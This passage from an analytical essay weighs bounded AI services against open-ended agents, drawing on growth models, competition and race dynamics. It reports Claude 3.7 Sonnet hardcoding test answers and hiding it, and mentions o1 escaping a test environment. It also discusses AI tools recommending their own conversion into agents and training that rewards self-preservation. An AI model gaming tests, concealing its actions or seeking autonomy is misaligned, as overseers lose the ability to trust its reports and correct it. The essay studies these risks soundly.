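The essay uses this example to explain how suddenly automation might arrive, but the same arithmetic applies to agents. If turning the general model into an open-ended agent is one more adaptation, it also costs about $1 billion. The agent then becomes affordable at about the same time as the services, before they have had years to supply most of the value. But services would spread faster too, so an agent might have only a short time to earn a large reward.

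Foundation models also weaken a practical argument for promoting services. One reader of Shah's summary argued that money and researchers devoted to bounded services are unavailable for work on open-ended agents. This argument was more convincing when each service needed its own model. A company that improves a foundation model to sell translation or programming is also improving the main component of a future agent.

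### Specialists and orchestrators

In *AI Prospects*, a newsletter that began in 2024, Drexler has since revised the picture to include these models. He now expects large general models to direct many smaller specialists. The newsletter's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (June 2025) supports this with a calculation. The computation needed to train a model depends on its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) multiplied by the amount of training data. The best amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the model's size.

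A developer could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion parameters each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each, for the price of one with 500 billion. The 100 models would have 10 times as many parameters in total as the large one, and the 10,000 would have 100 times as many. The smaller models would also do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar.

This overstates the advantage of specialists, because they would all have to learn many of the same things. Suppose a model needs 20 billion parameters for language and general knowledge. A model with 50 billion would have 30 billion left for its speciality, and a model with 5 billion couldn't learn the basics. Drexler also recognises that specialists have other disadvantages. Experts have to choose the data and judge the results, and somebody has to coordinate the finished models. Companies have found it easier to spend more money on a general model.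 But he expects AI to take over much of the work that specialists require, which would make them more attractive.

One of Drexler's examples is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Drexler calls this model an orchestrator and describes generality as its speciality. He finds the word "agentic" unhelpful because he thinks the important change is that AI systems can coordinate other systems.

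Even if thousands of narrow specialists did the work, the orchestrator directing them could still act as an agent. It interprets the request, chooses the specialists and keeps track of the whole job, so it is the part most likely to take on an open-ended aim. Drexler notes that an orchestrator with few abilities of its own could direct enormous AI resources. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suggests that firms would not save money by making an AI chief executive less general, because the job benefits from very broad ability.

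In AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026), Drexler proposes organising AI the way institutions organise large projects. People would choose among plans from competing AI systems, and specialised systems would carry out bounded parts of the chosen plan with fixed budgets. Human organisations sent spacecraft to the Moon this way, although no single person understood everything. Drexler concludes that even the largest projects don't need agents with open-ended goals, but allows that people may develop them anyway.

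A Moon landing suits Drexler's argument because it has a clear end, which a company's pursuit of profit lacks. He also says that he aims in these essays to explore what people could choose to do, not to predict what they will do. The essays make a good case that powerful AI can take the form of services, but they provide much less evidence that competing developers will be content with that.

### How services could become agents

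The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a system which only gives advice may recommend its own conversion into an agent. Suppose a charity asks an AI planner for the best way to raise £1 million with the resources it has. Those resources include the planner, which may be more capable than anyone on the staff, so the best plan could be to let the planner run the campaign. A plan could have nearly the same effect without explicitly putting the planner in charge, by requiring the staff to consult it before every decision and always follow its advice.

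One commenter replied that a tool told to do a limited task "and stop" would not create an agent, since an agent would carry on. Armstrong answered that the tool could suggest a plan that turned it into an agent, then stop as instructed. Telling the tool to stop doesn't limit what happens when somebody follows the plan.

But Armstrong's argument assumes that an agent is the best way to achieve the goal, which Drexler disputes. If the charity could order excellent services for writing appeals, finding donors and checking the accounts, a plan that used those services might be just as good and cost less. The planner would then have no reason to recommend an agent. If an agent worked better, the charity could still tell the planner to leave itself out of the plan, but it would get a worse result. Armstrong's argument is therefore strongest where agents would add a lot of value beyond what services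 can supply.

People may also turn a service into an agent themselves, through a series of small improvements. Another commenter asked Armstrong how anyone could prevent this when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". A company might first let its purchasing service remember past orders, then let it negotiate, then give it a budget and stop checking small payments, without ever deciding to build an agent.

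The decision rule treats building an agent as a single choice, but a company could build one gradually. Suppose the change takes 20 steps, each of which adds 0.25 in value, costs 0.05 and seems to add 0.1 in expected losses. The company approves every step, expecting to gain 5 in total for 3 in costs and losses. However, the risks may depend on the combination of capabilities. A system with only a long memory or only access to money can do little harm, while one with both may do much more. If the finished system's expected losses are really 6, costs and losses total 7 and exceed the gain of 5, even though every step looked profitable.

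Training could produce the same change without anybody adding features. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes got programs to pass tests by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Some users found that it also hid what it had done. Neither Anthropic nor the users wanted this, but training had rewarded passing tests. As with o1's escape from its test environment, though, nothing suggests the system had a goal beyond the task.

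Nate Soares's post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* makes a more general version of the argument, that systems able to complete long tasks will tend to behave as though they want things. A system that works for months has to notice setbacks and keep finding new ways to reach the same result. One commenter accepted that language models don't seem to have consistent preferences over time unless a prompt or the surrounding software gives them some, but did not think this contradicted the argument.

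Drexler replies, in essays including *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (November 2025), that AI develops under different pressures from living things. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, so every intelligence people have known came with a drive to survive. Developers, by contrast, select models for how well they do tasks. According to AI Prospects, a model can reason about goals and pursue them during a task without a long-term goal that organises everything it does.

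This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone brings a wish to survive, but it is less reassuring about very long tasks. A model does better on a five-year project if it keeps itself running and protects its budget, so training for such projects would reward both. Services would need to take on projects of this kind to supply the last few per cent of the value. As services handled longer projects, an agent would add less, but developers would also have less work to do to turn a service into an agent.

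## How much faster would an economy with autonomous agents grow?

Drexler's argument depends on how much value agents would add beyond what services could supply. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, comes closest to measuring this. It compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people, while in Agent World, AI systems can replace people in any job and make more copies of themselves. Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, but most of that difference comes from automating work, which services could do too.

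### How the model works

Both worlds start with the same population, capital and technology. In Tool World, output is:

Y = K^α (A·L)^(1−α)

Y is the economy's annual output. K is its physical capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the number of human workers. A is the level of technology, which multiplies what each worker can do. The exponent α measures how strongly output depends on capital, and Sytsma sets it at 0.35. If A·L doubles while capital stays the same, output rises by a factor of 2^0.65, or about 57%.

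Agent World adds AI workers:

Y = K^α (A(L + ωN))^(1−α)

N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent is worth. Sytsma varies ω from 1 to 10. Suppose there are 100 people and 100 agents, and each agent does the work of five people. The economy has the equivalent of 600 workers and produces 3.2 times as much as the 100 people would alone with the same capital and technology.

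The number of agents rises with the stock of computing hardware. Each year the economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level. From some year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help make more agents, so each unit of hardware supports more of them as prices fall. This creates a loop in which agents raise output, the economy spends part of the extra output on hardware, and the hardware runs more agents. The human population grows by less than 1% a year in both worlds.

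Agents also do research, which raises A. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, each AI researcher produces as many ideas as 1 to 20 people. New ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so keeping up the same rate of progress takes more and more research in both worlds.

### What 1,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of many of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from the ranges.

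| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by a median of 2.6 percentage points a year. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, but only by about 0.1 points. In those runs, agents were scarce and little better than people.

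By 2045 Agent World's output was 3.55 times Tool World's on average, but a typical run had a much smaller gap. Compounding the median growth rates for 20 years gives:

(1.046 / 1.020)^20 ≈ 1.65

Agent World therefore typically ended up about 65% richer. A minority of extreme runs raised the average. For example, if nine runs in ten ended with a ratio of 1.65 and the tenth with about 21, the mean would be 3.55. Some of Sytsma's runs were far more extreme, with Agent World's output several orders of magnitude larger.

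The two most important unknowns were how many agents a unit of hardware can support and how much the economy invests in hardware. Sytsma's range for the first runs from 1 agent per 100,000 units to 1 per 100, a factor of 1,000. Investment is easier to check. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and were forecast to spend about double that in 2026. American output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so this spending is more than 1% of output in 2025 and about 2.5% in 2026. Not all of it buys AI hardware, but investment is probably already well above the bottom of Sytsma's range for investment.

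Large gains also required agents to do nearly all the research. Agent World grew only slightly faster than Tool World when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers. When they made up at least 90%, it was growing much faster by 2045, although the RAND report gives the gap as 15, 25 and 30 percentage points a year in different places. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption may bring only a fraction of the benefits.

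Part of this threshold comes from measuring agents as a percentage of researchers. If there are 100 human researchers, it takes 100 agents to make the workforce 50% AI, 900 to make it 90% and 9,900 to make it 99%. If each agent is worth ten people, the workforce does the research of 1,100, 9,100 or 99,100 people. The group above 90% therefore includes economies with far more agents than the others. Their rapid growth doesn't show that replacing the last few human researchers has a special effect.

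Other forecasts vary even more widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade ranging from 0.1% to 30%. It attributes the range to different views on which jobs AI can do, how quickly institutions will let it do them, and whether it can automate innovation. Agent World assumes the optimistic view on all three. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected American output to stay close to its historical trend until 2030, and gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress.

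### How much safety would justify staying with tools?

Sytsma also calculated how large the safety benefits of Tool World would have to be to make up for its slower growth until 2045. They would have to be worth 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output for a planner who hardly minds risk, but only 1.2 times for a very cautious planner, who gives less weight to the few runs with extremely fast growth.

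These are low thresholds if agents might cause a catastrophe. The larger one is equivalent to a 23% increase in Tool World's output over the whole period. By the same method, the planner who hardly minds risk would reject agents if they created a 10% chance of losing all of that output, even without counting deaths. The thresholds would be higher if the difference in growth continued after 2045. Sytsma estimates that the safety benefits would then have to be worth between 2.4 and 7.7 times 2025 output.

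The model also suggests a strong incentive to hurry. In the median run, enabling agents to start multiplying a year earlier was worth about 60% of a year's output. These calculations are for society as a whole, but a company racing its rivals would consider only its own share of the gains and losses.

### How much of the result do the assumptions decide?

Sytsma acknowledges modelling the best case for agents. In Agent World, agents are safe and do what people want, nobody is unemployed for long, and electricity shortages appear only through the range of values for the number of agents. Agents are also perfect substitutes for workers, so the economy never runs short of something that only people can do.

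The ranges also favour agents. Even the worst agent is as productive as an average worker and as good at research as a human researcher, while the best tool doesn't quite double a researcher's productivity. Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising because the definition of Tool World ties its growth to the human population.

Tool World also leaves out much of what tools do. Its production equation has no term for AI, so tools can raise output only by helping researchers. A program that helps an accountant do twice as much work would not directly raise output. If tools made every worker 20% more productive, output would rise by about 13%, compared with the 3% that Tool World gains by 2045. Over 20 years, that 13% gain would add about 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, which would narrow the gap with Agent World but not close it.

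A very different model supports the direction of Sytsma's result. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) compares AI that can do jobs by itself with AI that can only advise people. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, although advice-only AI benefits the least knowledgeable workers more. This result is plausible, but Drexler's services can also work without people, so it doesn't show that an economy with agents would produce more than one with services.

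### A third world of automated services

To represent Drexler's services, the model needs a third world. Let S be the number of copies of services at work, and let v be the number of human workers each copy is worth:

Y = K^α (A(L + vS))^(1−α)

This is the Agent World equation with different letters. It does not depend on whether the AI workers have open-ended goals. If services could do the same work as agents with the same amount of computing power, Service World would grow as fast as Agent World.

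If services were less productive than agents, the size of the gap would depend on how much less productive they were. The table uses the earlier example of an economy with 100 people and 100 AI systems, in which each agent does the work of five people. Capital and technology are the same in every row.

| AI systems | Equivalent number of workers | Output (tools = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 100 | 1.00 |
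| Services half as productive as agents | 350 | 2.26 |
| Services 90% as productive as agents | 550 | 3.03 |
| Agents | 600 | 3.20 |

Services that were 90% as productive as agents would provide 92% of the gain from switching from tools to agents. An economy with agents would produce about 6% more than one with services. If agents' leads over services and tools each took 20 years to build up, the lead over services would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, and the lead over tools would add about 6 points.

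The gap could widen over time, because an economy that produces less can buy less hardware and support fewer AI researchers. But rapid growth shortens the time needed to make up a given shortfall. If the number of AI workers grows by 30% a year, an economy whose services are 10% less productive starts out about five months behind.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the work essential for growth and may leave some less important work to people. Output then grows with the supply of computing power. This result requires only that computers can do the work, so a complete set of AI services would be enough.

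### When some work still needs people

The RAND equations treat all labour as one kind of work, so an extra agent can always replace a missing worker. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, instead divide production into many essential tasks. A machine can replace a person at a task, but doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. However many meals a restaurant can cook, it can't serve more than its waiters can carry. Jones and Tonetti call such scarce tasks weak links.

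Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. They put all cognitive work at a third of the economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth.

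| Share of costs automated | Highest possible output (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.7 |
| 95% | 3.6 |
| 99% | 7.2 |
| 100% | No limit |

Workers could also move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, which would raise output further. Output would still be finite as long as some essential task needed people.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might spread, in a March 2026 draft whose numbers may change. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040, and explodes before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Growth in this faster case exceeds that in Sytsma's average Agent World, even though Jones and Tonetti's model includes weak links, so how fast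 machines improve matters as much as the bottlenecks do.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that the fastest case has since risen to 13% growth by 2040, and argues that even this is too low. The blogger expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. Shortages of energy or other inputs would still limit growth, but most bottlenecks would no longer be human. This is one person's forecast, and it depends heavily on progress in robotics. But a model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), also allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

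### Bottlenecks in AI research

Sytsma adds human and AI researchers together, so enough mediocre researchers can always match a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) considers this implausible. It would mean that a large enough group of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

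In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips, AI must become able to do more of the tasks, because otherwise the ones it can't do limit overall progress. It must also do more research with each unit of computing power, because otherwise the same amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

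Tadepalli estimates a rate of return of 3.45 for improvements in the range of tasks and 1.07 for improvements in efficiency. Progress keeps accelerating only if both rates are above 1. The estimates are uncertain enough that either could be below 1, and both were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. The model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for training models or running experiments could still stop the acceleration.

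In this model, near-complete automation raises research capacity far more than partial automation does. With unlimited computing power, AI that could do half of the research tasks would raise a team's capacity at most about sixfold. AI that could do 90% of them could raise it about 370-fold, because people could concentrate on the few tasks left. This supports Sytsma's view that partial automation of research brings limited gains. But Tadepalli counts the tasks AI can do regardless of the kind of system, and Drexler intends his services to cover AI research too.

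### Which tasks would be left?

Weak links limit how much AI can add to output overall, but they make automating the last few tasks very valuable. Suppose services could automate 95% of the economy and agents could automate 99%. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, services could raise output to at most 3.6 times its present level and agents to at most 7.2 times, so automating the extra 4% would double the maximum. In the RAND equations, by contrast, output is only about 6% lower with services than with agents if services are 10% less productive.

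Drexler's argument from value is therefore doubtful if agents can do even a small amount of essential work that services can't. But if agents and services leave the same tasks to people, the weak links give agents no advantage.

Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people will probably do for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. A robot would need great skill to do these jobs, and people may prefer a human anyway, but each has a natural end, so none requires an AI with an open-ended goal.

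*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking AI's work will be the final weak link, since explosive growth would be impossible if people still had to do the last 1% of the work by overseeing the other 99%. If so, firms would have a strong incentive to drop human checks, as Gwern predicted, but they could do so by having AI services check one another, without giving any system an open-ended goal.

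Open-ended agents would be most likely to speed up growth if the scarcest task were deciding what to do next. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses a simple model to argue that better agents will reduce the human effort a job takes, but that a job twice as large will still take about twice as much effort. People spend some of this effort explaining what they want and checking whether they got it.

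An agent that chose its own aims could save that effort, but it might produce things nobody wanted. These growth models don't subtract that loss, because they count everything AI workers produce as useful.

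## Would a small advantage be enough for agents to displace services?

If agents do slightly more than services for the same money, firms that use agents will earn slightly more. They can then expand faster than their rivals, but the rivals may copy them first, and many customers may not care about the difference. A small advantage can therefore take anywhere from months to a century to displace services, depending on the industry.

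### From an efficiency gap to a share of the economy

Suppose some firms run on agents and others on services, and all of them reinvest what they earn. Let r be the ratio of agent-run to service-run activity, and let g be the difference between their growth rates. Then:

r(t) = r(0)e^(gt)

If agents start with 1% of all activity, r(0) is 1/99. They reach half when r equals 1, which takes ln(99)/g years, or about 4.6/g.

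| Agents' lead in growth per year | Agents' share after 20 years | Years until agents reach half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.2% | 460 |
| 5 points | 2.7% | 92 |
| 20 points | 36% | 23 |
| 50 points | 99.6% | 9 |

The lead in growth depends on how often firms can reinvest as well as on the efficiency gap. Suppose £100 spent on agents brings in 5% more than £100 spent on services. If firms get their money back and spend it again once a year, the agent-run firms grow about 5 points a year faster. If they do so ten times a year, the lead is about 49 points. The same 5% gap would therefore take more than 90 years to bring agents to half of an industry that builds power stations, but less than ten years in a software business that recovers its costs in weeks. (The 3.8 points in the RAND study are no guide to g, because they compare agents with tools in two separate economies.)

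The formula also assumes the gap lasts. If a lead of 5 points halves every five years as services improve, agents never exceed 1.4% of activity. Even a lead of 50 points that fades at this rate would bring them to only 27%.

Copying could slow the spread of agents or speed it up. The heat pump company could give its services a better shared archive and remove much of an agent's advantage. But it could also buy an agent. Agents would then spread much faster than the formula predicts, because no firm would have to outgrow another. New technologies often spread this way. The formula also leaves out possible government intervention.

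### How much the market rewards a small lead

If two products are identical and one is 5% cheaper, nearly every customer will buy the cheaper one as soon as its maker can supply enough. In other contests only one side can win, however close the competitors are. Economists often describe them with a formula from Gordon Tullock. If the agent side has strength a and the service side has strength b, then:

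agents' chance of winning = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive a small lead is. If agents are 5% stronger, they win 51% of the time when m is 1, 62% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 100. Races between high-frequency traders are close to the last case, because a firm whose order arrives a few millionths of a second late gets nothing. Wars can be similar. The side that loses fewer drones in the first exchange outnumbers its enemy in the second, so its lead grows.

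However, the most decisive contests tend to involve the bounded tasks that Drexler calls tactical, such as missile guidance. A small lead would favour open-ended agents only if deciding what to do next were itself a winner-take-all contest.

Some writers think the development of advanced AI is such a contest. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the first developer might gain control of entire markets, whereas firms in ordinary competition over productivity keep roughly proportional positions. But the paper acknowledges that this may be wrong if several developers succeed at about the same time, or if spies and independent inventors spread the technology.

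Data could turn a small lead into a large one. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, describe how a dominant firm can use its private data to build better agents, attract more users and collect still more data. But they also say that for many tasks, further improvements bring less and less benefit, so cheap systems may be good enough for most people even if better ones exist. They are comparing good agents with worse ones, but the same reasoning applies to services. A customer who is satisfied with a translation service won't pay for an agent that translates slightly better.

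Customers also differ in how much they would lose from a mistake. Suppose an agent does a job for £95 and a service does it for £100, but the agent fails on 2 more jobs in every 1,000. The agent is better for customers who would lose less than £2,500 from a failure (£5 divided by 0.002). A hospital or a bank might lose far more and would then choose the service. Both products would survive in this market, and making the agent £1 cheaper would win over only the customers who would lose between £2,500 and £3,000.

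### When services keep the work that agents do better

Services might keep some work even if agents were better at everything. The economic theory of comparative advantage explains why. Suppose each system can do one of two jobs:

| | Projects planned per day | Contracts checked per day |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10 | 110 |
| Service | 1 | 100 |

The agent is better at both jobs, but its advantage is much larger at planning. If the agent plans projects and the service checks contracts, a firm with one of each gets through 10 projects and 100 contracts a day. If they swap jobs, the firm gains 10 contracts and loses 9 projects. The firm therefore does best to keep the service on contracts, unless it can get another agent.

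This protection disappears if agents and services draw on the same scarce computing power. The firm can then run an agent on the chip that would have run the service. The agent would check 110 contracts on that chip and the service only 100, so the service gets no work. Services are protected only if they can use something that agents can't, such as older chips with too little memory for an agent.

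People face a similar problem. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports a warning that AI systems already share energy and computing power with humanity, and that AI that can copy itself efficiently would eventually divert resources people need to survive.

Scarce computing power can also favour services. The script that processed patient reports cost about a sixth as much per report as the agent did. At that ratio, even a firm run entirely by agents would use the script for this job. Services can therefore remain common while an agent decides what they all work on, so their number would be weak evidence of which kind of system was in charge.

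### Does competition favour AI with fewer restraints?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to favour agents, especially those with the weakest restraints. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies adapt them to different purposes, build new versions from old ones and abandon those that do badly.

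Hendrycks then imagines companies giving their agents different rules. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the first one's options, plus some illegal ones. It will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable and nobody notices, so its owner will grow and other companies will copy it.

Open-ended goals could spread in the same way. In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company has spent a year writing detailed instructions for an AI that produces advertisements. The results are good, so the company starts asking the AI for whole campaigns based on past successes. Companies in this position may eventually give their AI systems bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse lose business to competitors that have done so.

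The first step has the same weakness as Gwern's proof that an agent can always match a tool, since the losses from one discovered crime may exceed the profits from a hundred undiscovered ones. Hendrycks has better evidence that developers will give up safety for performance. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess about 20 years later, was far stronger but much harder to understand. Developers have continued to give up transparency for performance, though this hasn't required giving their systems open-ended goals.

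The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks confuses two kinds of selection. Wild animals became selfish because the selfish ones left more descendants. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they have, but people decide which dogs breed, and for most breeds they have chosen obedient ones. Developers and customers similarly decide which AI systems to copy. If they want obedient systems, competition between companies will produce more obedience.

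Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where airlines compete hard and flying has become much safer. Passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. But a plane crash harms the passengers themselves, while an agent that breaks the law for its owner mostly harms other people, so the owner has less reason to demand a safer agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure, and adds that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals.

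A breeder's control is also limited by the breeder's tests. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 jobs, a developer who tests it on 10,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. Müller and colleagues also expect the most useful systems to be harder to control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program's task ends with the game, so chess programs are weak evidence about systems with open-ended goals.

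Boudry and Friederich accept that a domesticated system can still be dangerous, since some people breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal AI. Their reply is a good reason to doubt that markets will produce selfish AI by accident, but it is less reassuring if buyers want an agent that makes as much money as possible and has few rules to slow it down.

### The race to build it first

Developers may also take risks because they want to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its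 own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and it now runs an extra risk in those cases, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

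s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety. The table uses the model's formulas with μ set to 2, which means differences in ability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
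| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity always raises the danger, and more teams usually do. Information can raise it too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. The danger falls as ability matters more relative to risk-taking.

The same set-up can represent a choice between services and agents. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 can each build safe services or an open-ended agent. The agent improves a team's score by 5% of the range of abilities, but causes a disaster with probability d if that team wins. If both teams build services, each wins half the time. A team that switches to an agent wins about 55% of the time, so it gains only if 0.55(1 − d) is more than 0.5, which requires d to be below about 9%. With an enmity of 0.5, d must be below about 4%.

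If the agent's advantage were half the range of abilities, a team that switched from services to an agent would win 87.5% of the time and would accept a risk of up to 43%. A team whose rival already had an agent would accept up to 75%, because it would have only a 12.5% chance of winning with services. If the risk is between 43% and 75%, each team prefers to build whatever the other builds. A small advantage is therefore enough to start a race only if the teams think agents are fairly safe, though a team that underestimates the danger will race even when they are not.

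In two recent models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, high risk can also restrain competitors. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies. When the risk is high, firms slow down to let safety catch up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

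Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that a firm is more willing to stop if its rival will see it stop and can do the same. This is compatible with the earlier finding that information is dangerous, because the two models involve different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how able their rivals are and then choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms see what their rivals do and can respond. Developers might therefore be safer if they could check that nobody was running an open-ended agent, but less safe if they learned that a rival was about to finish one.

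Trust between firms also matters. In *Racing to Ruin*, every outcome ends in disaster if each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a reckless type that never stops. The heads of two AI labs have described a similar problem. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

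People may also race when it isn't in their interest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and an unsafe option that was faster and paid more but exposed them to accumulating risk. Their choices depended on their attitudes to risk, but also on early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that real developers and governments make a similar mistake, because racing puts them in more danger and makes their rivals more likely to race.

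### One developer or most of the market

Even if almost every developer preferred services, one could still build an open-ended agent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a risky step alone, the least cautious one determines whether it is taken. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

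Suppose each of 72 developers independently has a 1% chance of building such an agent in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.99^72 ≈ 52%

With five developers it would be about 5%. Most of the 72 projects probably lacked the money and computing power to build the most capable systems, so 5% may be the better estimate for now. That figure would rise if the technology became cheap enough for many more groups to use.

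A developer might build the first agent for prestige or because it misjudged the risk, even if the agent offered no competitive advantage. Agents would become dominant only if many other firms copied that developer or it outgrew them. Hendrycks has good reason to say that careful developers can't stop others from building less restrained agents. But his claim that those agents will outcompete the careful developers' systems holds only if the agents have a lasting advantage.

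A small initial share would not hold agents back for long if their growth advantage were large. An agent-run firm with 0.01% of all activity would need about 184 years to reach half if it grew 5 percentage points a year faster than the rest, but only 18 years if it grew 50 points faster. Starting at 0.01% rather than 1% only doubles the time. The firm could also do serious damage long before it reached half, for instance by breaking into other companies' computers. Its rivals might also build their own agents as soon as they saw it pulling ahead.

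## What are developers and investors paying for?

The leading AI companies say they want to build superintelligence, but most of their income comes from businesses, which pay them largely for help with software and office work. The companies' accounts are good evidence of what customers want from agents today, but weaker evidence of what investors expect, because a high share price can reflect either growing sales or hopes for machines that don't exist yet.

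### What developers say they are building

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company" (quoted in Kolt, 2026, *Superintelligence and Law*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which many copies of a model use computers, work together and complete tasks lasting weeks without supervision.

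These plans clearly call for AI that acts, but they may not call for AI with open-ended goals. A highly autonomous system could still do one job at a time, and the AI "geniuses" Amodei describes finish their tasks.

Other companies' definitions leave even more room for services. Fletcher and Khan (2026) report in *Pathways to AGI* that Google DeepMind defines AGI as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and that Microsoft describes it as the point where AI can match people at all tasks. Neither definition mentions autonomy, and Drexler's services could meet both if "AI" can mean a collection of systems. Leaked documents showed that Microsoft and OpenAI had also agreed that OpenAI would have to generate $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI. A company could meet that condition by selling only bounded services.

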